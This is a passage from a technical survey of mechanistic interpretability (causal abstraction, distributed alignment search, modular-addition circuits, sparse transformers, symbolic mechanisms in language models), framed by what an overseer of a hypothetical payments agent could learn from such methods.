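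The network's output will match the algorithm's only if the researchers have moved the right part of the network's state. The output stays false if they move nothing, and if they move everything, it becomes the output for D, E, F, F, which is also false.

But one replacement can't rule out every other algorithm. Suppose the network only stored the first object and made all the comparisons at the end. Replacing the stored A with D would then give D, A, B, C, for which the answer is also true. The source input D, D, E, F distinguishes the two algorithms. The answer would stay the same under the equality algorithm, because "w = x" is true in both runs, but would become true under the algorithm that stores the first object.

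### Finding a variable that involves many neurons

Earlier versions of the test copied the activations of particular neurons, which fails when a variable doesn't have neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Let p be "a manager has approved the payment" and q be "the invoice is valid". The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

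h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it pays if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It never makes a mistake, because the sum is 1.88 when both conditions hold and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose researchers take h₁ to be the variable for p. In the base run, the invoice is valid but the manager hasn't approved it, and the units have the values (−0.34, 0.94). In the source run, both conditions hold, and the values are (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source run into the base run gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54. The network then doesn't pay the invoice, although the algorithm would.

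The algorithm is still present, because the two hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If researchers undo the rotation, the base run is at (0, 1) and the source run is at (1, 1). They copy the first coordinate from the source run into the base run, which gives (1, 1). Rotating that point forward gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "pay".

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds such rotations automatically. (The "alignment" in the name is between variables and activations.) With R for the rotation, the state after a replacement is

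h_new = R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source)

where S keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and K does the opposite. The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R until the network's outputs after replacements match the algorithm's as often as possible. The remaining coordinates are for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them. Researchers originally had to choose by hand how many coordinates each variable gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number.

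Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small three-layer network trained on the equality task, with random vectors as objects. The network was perfectly accurate even on objects that were not in its training data. In the first layer, the search found directions for both equalities with an accuracy of up to 100%, while no assignment to individual neurons exceeded 73%. The accuracy fell to at most 67% in the second layer and to about 50%, which is chance, in the third. The algorithm that stores the first object scored close to chance in every layer. All these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

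They also tested whether the directions for "w = x" hold the result of the comparison or just copies of the objects. A second search tried to split off a code for the first object and did no better than chance. They also trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the ninth of its twelve layers, they found a variable, with 100% accuracy, for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But this variable split almost perfectly into separate codes for the two words. An overseer could similarly be misled by directions that seem to encode "the recipient is on the approved list". They may encode only the recipient's name, and the agent may do the check later or, in unfamiliar cases, not at all.

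### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation map to be a rotation. Any map will do as long as researchers can reverse it, because they have to turn the edited coordinates back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition empty. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The theorem has five assumptions:

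- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are still random and one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one internal state that leads to it.
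- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

All of these are plausible. The third can fail because some language models can't produce certain words whatever their internal state, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Each layer has only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so one can choose new coordinates that each take a different value for every state. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, like a serial number. To read "w = x" from its assigned coordinate, the map looks up the input with that serial number and computes whether w equals x. It could compute any other property of the input in the same way.

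Now suppose researchers replace that coordinate in the base run. That coordinate then has the serial number of D, E, F, F, while the others still have the serial number of A, A, B, C. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can send it to any internal state that isn't already in use. The algorithm's answer for this combination is true, and by the third assumption, some internal state makes the network answer true as well. A slight change to that state doesn't alter the answer, so there is a region of such states. The region contains uncountably many states, but there are only countably many possible combinations, so some state in the region is always free. The map sends the combination to a free state, and the network gives the predicted answer.

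In this construction, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Even a network that worked like Goodale and Mascarenhas's lookup table would count as having a recipient variable if it met the five assumptions.

### Experiments with more powerful maps

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and measured their accuracy on held-out data.

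They began with the equality task. With rotations, they got the same pattern as Geiger and colleagues, with much lower scores in the third layer. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which hadn't learned the task. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high accuracy.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order Juana, Kristi, Juana or Juana, Kristi, Kristi. Sutter and colleagues tested four models with between 31 million and 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Only the two largest had learned the task, but the powerful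 maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

A third experiment is more informative because the correct answer was known in advance. Let a, b and c each be an equality between two objects. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same result. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second. With rotations, the method that the network had learned scored about 100% in the relevant layer, while the other method scored around 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With powerful maps, both methods scored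 almost perfectly in both networks, so researchers using these maps could not have told which method either network followed.

In the equality task, even the powerful maps scored only around 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, although the theorem guarantees a map for it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map to only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never scored above 55%. They suspect that the required function was too complicated for their map to represent. So the theorem's worst case doesn't always arise in practice, but it arises often enough that a high score alone is weak evidence.

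### Several algorithms in one network

Simple maps have a related problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". Someone who wanted to edit the variable "at least one is true" would find it in the first algorithm but not the second.

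Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found that both fitted the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 different locations for the two algorithms in the network, not counting those that were smaller versions of others. Each variable had to occupy a group of neurons, without even a rotation, so powerful maps can't explain the result. When they trained many such networks on various logical functions, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

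Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of rival explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to large models, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears there should explain why.

They also considered the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does, and more than one explanation can do this. This is reasonable for an overseer as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. "Recipient" and "last name mentioned" don't, because they differ whenever a message ends with somebody else's name.

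### Making a high score harder to get

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This blocks the construction in the proof, because a rotation can't assign arbitrary serial numbers. The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store variables along straight directions. There is some reason to expect this, since a single layer can read a linearly stored variable. The experiment with two known methods also supports it, because only the simpler maps identified the right method. But Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks, an older architecture, that store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear form, and a search limited to rotations would miss such variables.

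Linear maps can also produce misleading scores. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks and found that its accuracy was no better than chance on small ones. Accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because the search had so much random structure to choose from. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps were supplying part of the solution.

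Researchers could penalize complicated maps instead of banning them. The results on training suggest that this would partly work. Only a complicated map succeeded in an untrained model, while simpler ones sufficed once the model had learned the task, so the complexity needed to reach a given score is informative beyond the score itself. This approach assumes that a network stores the variables it uses in a relatively simple way, and that researchers have a non-arbitrary measure of simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes had the same debate years earlier and never settled it. Simplicity also didn't decide between the rival explanations of the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

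A better test tries the map on new kinds of input. The map in the proof is extremely overfitted, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would work on inputs it wasn't built for. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, powerful maps still worked perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. This is the strongest evidence that the method can detect something the model learned in training.

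The test relies on the new inputs differing from the old ones in the ways that matter, which is hard to judge in advance. In the equality task, the test objects were new random vectors, yet the maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network. Using new objects also didn't help distinguish the two known methods.

Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and compare the scores. This assumes that the untrained network's score shows how much the map can achieve by itself, which is doubtful. The smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, perhaps because training had made their internal states harder for the map to use. The comparison is also useless when the untrained network already scores 100%, so it only works with restricted maps. And it can't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. A better control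 for that purpose is a network trained to use a known alternative, as in the experiment with two methods.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter definition of when a network implements an algorithm. Each step of the algorithm must correspond to a definite part of the network that carries it out, whereas the usual definition requires only that the effects of interventions match. They leave open how often real cases meet the stricter condition.

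Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without proposing what that algorithm is. They generate variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether one network's variants resemble the other network as closely as they resemble their own original. They tested the method on hand-built networks that used six different algorithms to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. An overseer could use such a test to check whether an update had changed how the payments agent works, but it wouldn't reveal what the agent was doing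 before or after. The test also measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one network's states into the other's, so it relies on an assumption similar to the one behind rotations.

### What an overseer can infer

Suppose an overseer matches a few directions in the payments agent to the algorithm's recipient variable, using a rotation as the map. The test messages contain new names and wordings, and the same search fails on an untrained copy of the network. In 99% of replacements, the money goes to the person the algorithm predicts. This is good evidence that, for similar messages, changing those directions redirects the money as changing a recipient variable would, with a failure rate of about 1%.

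The evidence for reading the variable is weaker. The search finds where the variable is, but the overseer still has to learn from labelled examples which value stands for Carol. The replacement may also work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which critics of distributed alignment search argued that interventions can activate such pathways, and defenders replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That reply is adequate if the overseer wants to redirect the money, but not if the overseer wants to know where it is about to go, because in normal operation the agent might take the recipient from somewhere else.

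A goal slot would be even harder to verify, because interchange interventions only insert values that the network produces on some actual input. Wentworth's plan would insert a goal composed by the overseer, which the network may never have represented in that slot. Even a perfect score on interchange interventions would leave it unclear how the network would behave with that goal inserted.

A score can't replace a proof either. If 1,000 random replacements all succeed, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would fail, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. That bound doesn't cover messages a fraudster writes to confuse the agent. An average score can also hide a whole category of inputs for which the explanation is wrong, unless researchers split the inputs into groups and check each one.

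A low score, however, is poor evidence that a variable is missing. In the network that computes "p and q", copying one neuron failed to find the algorithm, but a rotation of 20 degrees was enough to find it. An overseer who searches for the recipient and finds nothing may have chosen the wrong layer, the wrong kind of map or the wrong algorithm.

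## Experiments on small networks whose task is fully known

Someone who searches a language model for a recipient variable can't be sure that the model needs one. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a task and training a small network on it, because they then know which quantities the task requires and the right answer for every input. They can also construct inputs on which rival algorithms give different answers, retrain the network from different starting weights, and save copies during training to see when a mechanism appears. McCoy and colleagues' work on networks that process letter sequences has the same advantage.

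There is usually more than one algorithm that solves a task, so knowing the task isn't enough to tell which one a network has learned. The most closely studied example is modular addition.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

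Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It represents each number as a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at an angle of α = 300° and 3 is at β = 90°. The network has the cosines and sines of these angles, and it adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87

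sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β = (−0.87) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score more than 0.998, so a small error could give a wrong answer the highest score. The network therefore uses five circles that arrange the numbers differently. Adding one moves a number 14/113 of a turn on one circle and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total score of 5, while the next number up gets about −2.

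Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. When Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's scores with the closest fit of the formula, the loss on unseen pairs, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The exact rule did better than the network that approximates it, as one would expect on Smolensky's view.

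Training built up this mechanism while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Until then, tests of the network's behaviour alone would have missed the systematic mechanism.

### A different way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in another way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them, so that both input numbers always got the same weight. Instead of adding the angles, these networks found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. For 4 and 9, which have the same sum, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs with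 the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and the one that adds angles the Clock.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With γ for the angle of a possible answer, the score on one circle is

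|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

The first factor in the Pizza's score is 0 when the two numbers are opposite on the circle, while the Clock's score has only the second factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles compensates for the zeros, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

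The difference would matter for editing the sum. In a Clock network, the sum affects the answer in the same way whichever two numbers produced it, while in a Pizza network its effect depends on how far apart the numbers were, so it doesn't behave quite like a variable. Both kinds of network answer correctly. Small changes in width or in the strength of attention determined which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm.

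*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem implies that a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. The networks do something similar with approximate lists. Each neuron responds when the answer belongs to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the output layer adds up the neurons' contributions. This also works when the modulus is a prime such as 113, which can't be split into smaller factors as 91 can. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number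 of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the claim that the two architectures learn different circuits. They grouped all the neurons in each representation, compared hundreds of circuits, and found that the groups have equivalent shapes in both architectures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among periodic features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images.

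It is well established that many kinds of networks solve this task with periodic features, but it is less settled how cleanly they do so. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) observes that each neuron in a two-layer network gradually settles on a single frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from such neurons gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a single neuron on the task doesn't always produce a single frequency.

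Researchers took several years to reach this point, even though modular addition is a simple task. Part of the difficulty is that two networks can use the same algorithm at one level of description and different algorithms at another. The abstract account by McCracken and colleagues covers both the Clock and the Pizza, but an overseer couldn't tell from it that a network has trouble adding numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle.

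### Turning a network into code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried out Tegmark and Omohundro's plan on a small scale in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their automatic system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and then tries to turn the network into a short Python program. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores any information it keeps from earlier items in a single vector, the hidden state.

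MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights. One can often rotate or stretch the hidden state and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behaviour, and MIPS uses this freedom to turn as many weights as possible into zeros and other whole numbers. Next, it records the hidden states on many inputs. If they form tight clusters, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits, and if they lie on a grid, it treats the grid points as integers. This turns the network into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce it.

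When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters. These stood for two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. With b for the carried digit and c and d for the next two input digits, the program that MIPS extracted computes

new digit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the addition method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including numbers far longer than those in the tests. MIPS didn't automate the proof, but such a proof is the kind of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

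The simplification step makes programs much easier to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without simplification extracted a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them up. An overseer could check the simplified program at a glance, but would need a long time to see what the unsimplified one does.

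MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the other 30 MIPS failed to extract what a network had learned. One cause was noise in hidden states that nearly formed a grid. The noise made a few entries in the resulting table wrong, and the search for a formula needs a correct table. This happened when the task was to subtract one absolute value from another, although a person could still guess the formula from the table. The other main cause was that some networks computed with continuous quantities, so their hidden states formed no clusters for MIPS to find. This happened when the task was to report the most frequent digit so far.

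MIPS could also fail when a task became only slightly harder. It extracted a program for the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) but not for the last four. It succeeded on running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, and on binary addition but not addition in any base from 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues think many of the failures came close to succeeding, and that better rounding tools and support for continuous variables would fix some of them. They may be right, but every task on the list has a correct program of a few lines, which is about the easiest case for the plan.

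### Keeping a count or counting again

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a task that depends on the number of items shown, which never appears as a symbol. The network sees between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and must produce the same number of responses before it stops. One program that solves the task keeps a count that goes up with each item and down with each response, plus a variable for whether the signal has come. Another counts the items and the responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

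Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search and found that the program with a single count was the better match for recurrent networks. Nobody had built a counter into these networks or shown them a numeral. But the count was not confined to particular neurons. In one network, the activity of two neurons followed the count closely, yet copying their activity from one run to another had the predicted effect only 40% of the time.

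The count was also graded, meaning that it behaved partly like a point on a continuous scale. Swaps between runs failed more often when the counts were large, and when the old and new counts were far apart. In a conventional program, replacing 3 with 17 works as reliably as replacing 3 with 4. The network may handle large counts worse because it gets more training on small ones, which it has to count through to reach any larger number. The search for the variable also used more examples with small counts, so the measurement may contribute to the effect. If a payments agent stored amounts in this way, an overseer could probably change 900 dollars to 905, but might get an unexpected result when changing it to 20.

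The variables became much harder to identify when Grant and colleagues made a small change to the task, using the same symbol for items and responses. Neither the program with one count nor the program with two matched the recurrent networks well when the translation map was a rotation. With a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, both programs scored above 95%. Both can fit because the single count is the difference between the other two, and a linear map can compute a difference. Another program reached only 89%, so the map couldn't make every program fit. Grant and colleagues conclude that people can recover a variable for the count through the map, change it, and get the behaviour they want, but they don't conclude that these networks have a separate variable for it.

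Small transformers solved the task by recalculating the total at every step instead of keeping a running count. The network adds 1 for each item in the sequence so far, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops when the total is zero. Each attention layer can only use what the layers below it have already computed, so passing a running count from one item to the next would take another layer for each step. A two-layer transformer can't do this for 20 items. To confirm that the network recalculates the total, Grant and colleagues replaced its entire state at one step, after the first layer, with the state from another run. The behaviour stayed the same in 96% of cases, because the network recalculated the total from the rest of the sequence. In a one-layer transformer, they could change the stopping point every time by adding the contribution of an extra item or response to the sum.

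Some of the two-layer transformers also relied partly on a shortcut, using each symbol's position in the sequence, which normally indicates how many items have appeared. When Grant and colleagues inserted blank symbols to break this connection, the match with the summing algorithm rose from 80% to 94%.

The recurrent networks and the transformers do the task equally well, but an overseer could overwrite the count only in the recurrent ones. The transformers recompute the count from all the items at each step, so the overseer would have to alter what each item contributes to the sum. This result depends on the transformers being shallow. Grant and colleagues also note that a model that writes out its reasoning can put a running total in the text and read it back, which gives it a memory that its layers don't provide.

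### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a task closer to the problem of finding Carol's role in a message. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 38 million weights to read programs of 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and then answer a final question about the value of one variable. To find the value of z, the network has to go from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The chain leading to the answer had up to four steps, and each program included other chains as distractions.

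The network learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then jumped to 56% accuracy by answering with the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This shortcut works fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. After about 14,000 steps, the network began to learn a general method, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%. Five more training runs from different starting weights went through the same stages.

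Wu and colleagues traced the general method by changing the number at the start of a chain, then copying parts of the network's state from a run on the changed program into a run on the original. In the example, the value 8 first reaches the position of b in the line q = b, then, in a later layer, the position of q in z = q, and finally the position where the network gives its answer. One attention head carried the value across both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses the same operation instead of learning each step separately.

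They also found 10 directions in the network's activity that encode numbers and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only these directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Wu and colleagues also left 10% of the combinations of a variable with a number out of the training data. The network handled these combinations as well as the others, which is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would lack unless they implemented a symbol system. It also followed chains of up to 13 steps, although it was trained on chains of at most four.

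However, when the answer was on the first line, the fully trained network still usually took the shortcut, moving that number straight to the end in the earliest layers without following the chain. It used the general method only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. Both methods gave correct answers on programs of the usual length, so accuracy there did not show which one the network was using. On programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line and stayed high when it was further down.

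This makes oversight harder. Suppose a payments agent had learned to pay the first person named in a message, and to work out the recipient properly only when that rule fails. An overseer who found the variable representing the recipient in the difficult messages could change it to control those payments. In the easy messages, the agent would use the simpler rule, so changing the variable might have no effect.

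Wu and colleagues also looked inside the network for a complete table of variables and their values. They trained probes on the network's state at the end of each line. The best probes recovered the full table only 9% of the time and an individual variable's value 31% of the time. The network holds the information it needs to answer, but not in one place where someone could read the program's whole state.

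### Networks trained to be readable

In all these experiments, researchers tried to understand networks after training, but they can also change the training to make the networks easier to understand. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost all the weights differ from zero, so each neuron affects many others. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

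Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

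One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit therefore stores the type of quotation mark in one place and reads it in another, which is very close to how a conventional program uses a variable.

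The circuit for nested lists is less tidy. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It computes the fraction of symbols so far that are opening brackets and checks whether this is above a threshold, whereas a programmer would count the brackets that are still open. Two opening brackets among eight symbols give a fraction of 0.25, but the same two among 20 symbols give only 0.1. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment earlier in the code. The model therefore has a readable quantity that only approximates nesting depth, and the circuit shows where the approximation fails.

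A third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a piece of text. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns the value. When the value is needed later, the circuit locates that place by the name and retrieves what is stored there. This is a simple form of binding in which the name serves as an address. Gao and colleagues understood this circuit only partially, and circuits for more complex tasks often used nodes that also did other work.

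*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the remaining weights each had an explanation that people could understand. The same method found far fewer such weights in a small dense model from the Pythia family.

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser makes it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems.

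Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with linear maps called bridges that convert between the models' activity at each layer. When they edited the sparse model's activity representing the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training a sparse model to match a large system only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception. This would take far less computation than replacing the large system, but the overseer would have to trust the bridge, which is a translation map like those that Sutter and colleagues studied.

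### From small networks to large ones

The main advantage of these experiments is that Wu and colleagues could check every reading, because they had written the programs and knew the value of each variable. No one has those values for a large model working as a payments agent. Its decision may depend on whether an invoice looks suspicious or a customer sounds impatient, and there may be no correct value to compare a reading with.

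The researchers also chose conditions in which symbolic structure was likely to appear. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues found that networks could do well on simpler programs using only shortcuts, so they redesigned the training data until the shortcuts stopped working. Nobody designs the training text of a commercial language model that carefully. Grant and colleagues point out that networks tend to match simple algorithms when the task is narrow and cut off from the complexity of real experience. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. Success rates from such experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often the same method would work on a large model.

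It isn't clear whether size makes the problem easier or harder. In Grant and colleagues' recurrent networks, wider hidden states gave a cleaner count, and a deep transformer has room for running totals that a shallow one lacks. But Gao and colleagues think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Experiments on small networks can't settle the question, because the tasks that would settle it are too hard for those networks.

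Small networks can still suggest what to test in large ones. After Gao and colleagues worked out why their sparse model misjudged long nested lists, they gave the same lists to dense models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not traced. The dense models made the same mistake.

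## Interventions that find symbolic processing in large language models

Researchers can choose a commercial language model's prompts but not its training text. When two prompts differ in only one variable, interchange interventions between their runs show which parts of the model carry that variable. Researchers have used this approach to find mechanisms that resemble symbol processing in open models with tens of billions of weights. McCoy and colleagues go further by replacing a model's representation of its whole input with the output of a formula based on tensor products.

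### A rule about arbitrary words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, picks up a simple rule. A prompt might contain the lines "iac, ilege, iac" and "ptest, yi, ptest", followed by the unfinished line "ks, ixe". The right continuation is "ks", because the third item in each line repeats the first. Yang and colleagues call this rule ABA. They also used a rule called ABB, in which the third item repeats the second.

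The items are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. Yang and colleagues picked them at random, so the model couldn't answer by remembering which tokens tend to occur together. It still completed 95% of the prompts correctly. To do this with a lookup table, the model would need a row for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so it probably has a general method. The experiments test whether that method uses variables.

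Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the items within a line. If the third item matches the first, they mark it as an A, and if it matches the second, they mark it as a B. They pass on the position of the matching item and leave out which token it is, so "iac" and "ptest" get the same mark.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, gather the marks from the ends of the earlier lines and predict the next one. In the example, they predict A.
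- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that occupies position A in the unfinished line and output it, which gives "ks".

A and B work like pointers in a conventional program, which hold the location of a value instead of the value itself.

### Separating the variable from the word

An attention head that carries "A" is hard to tell apart from one that carries "ks", because both lead to the same answer. Yang and colleagues separated them by comparing three kinds of prompt:

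| Prompt | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Variable | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | A | ks |
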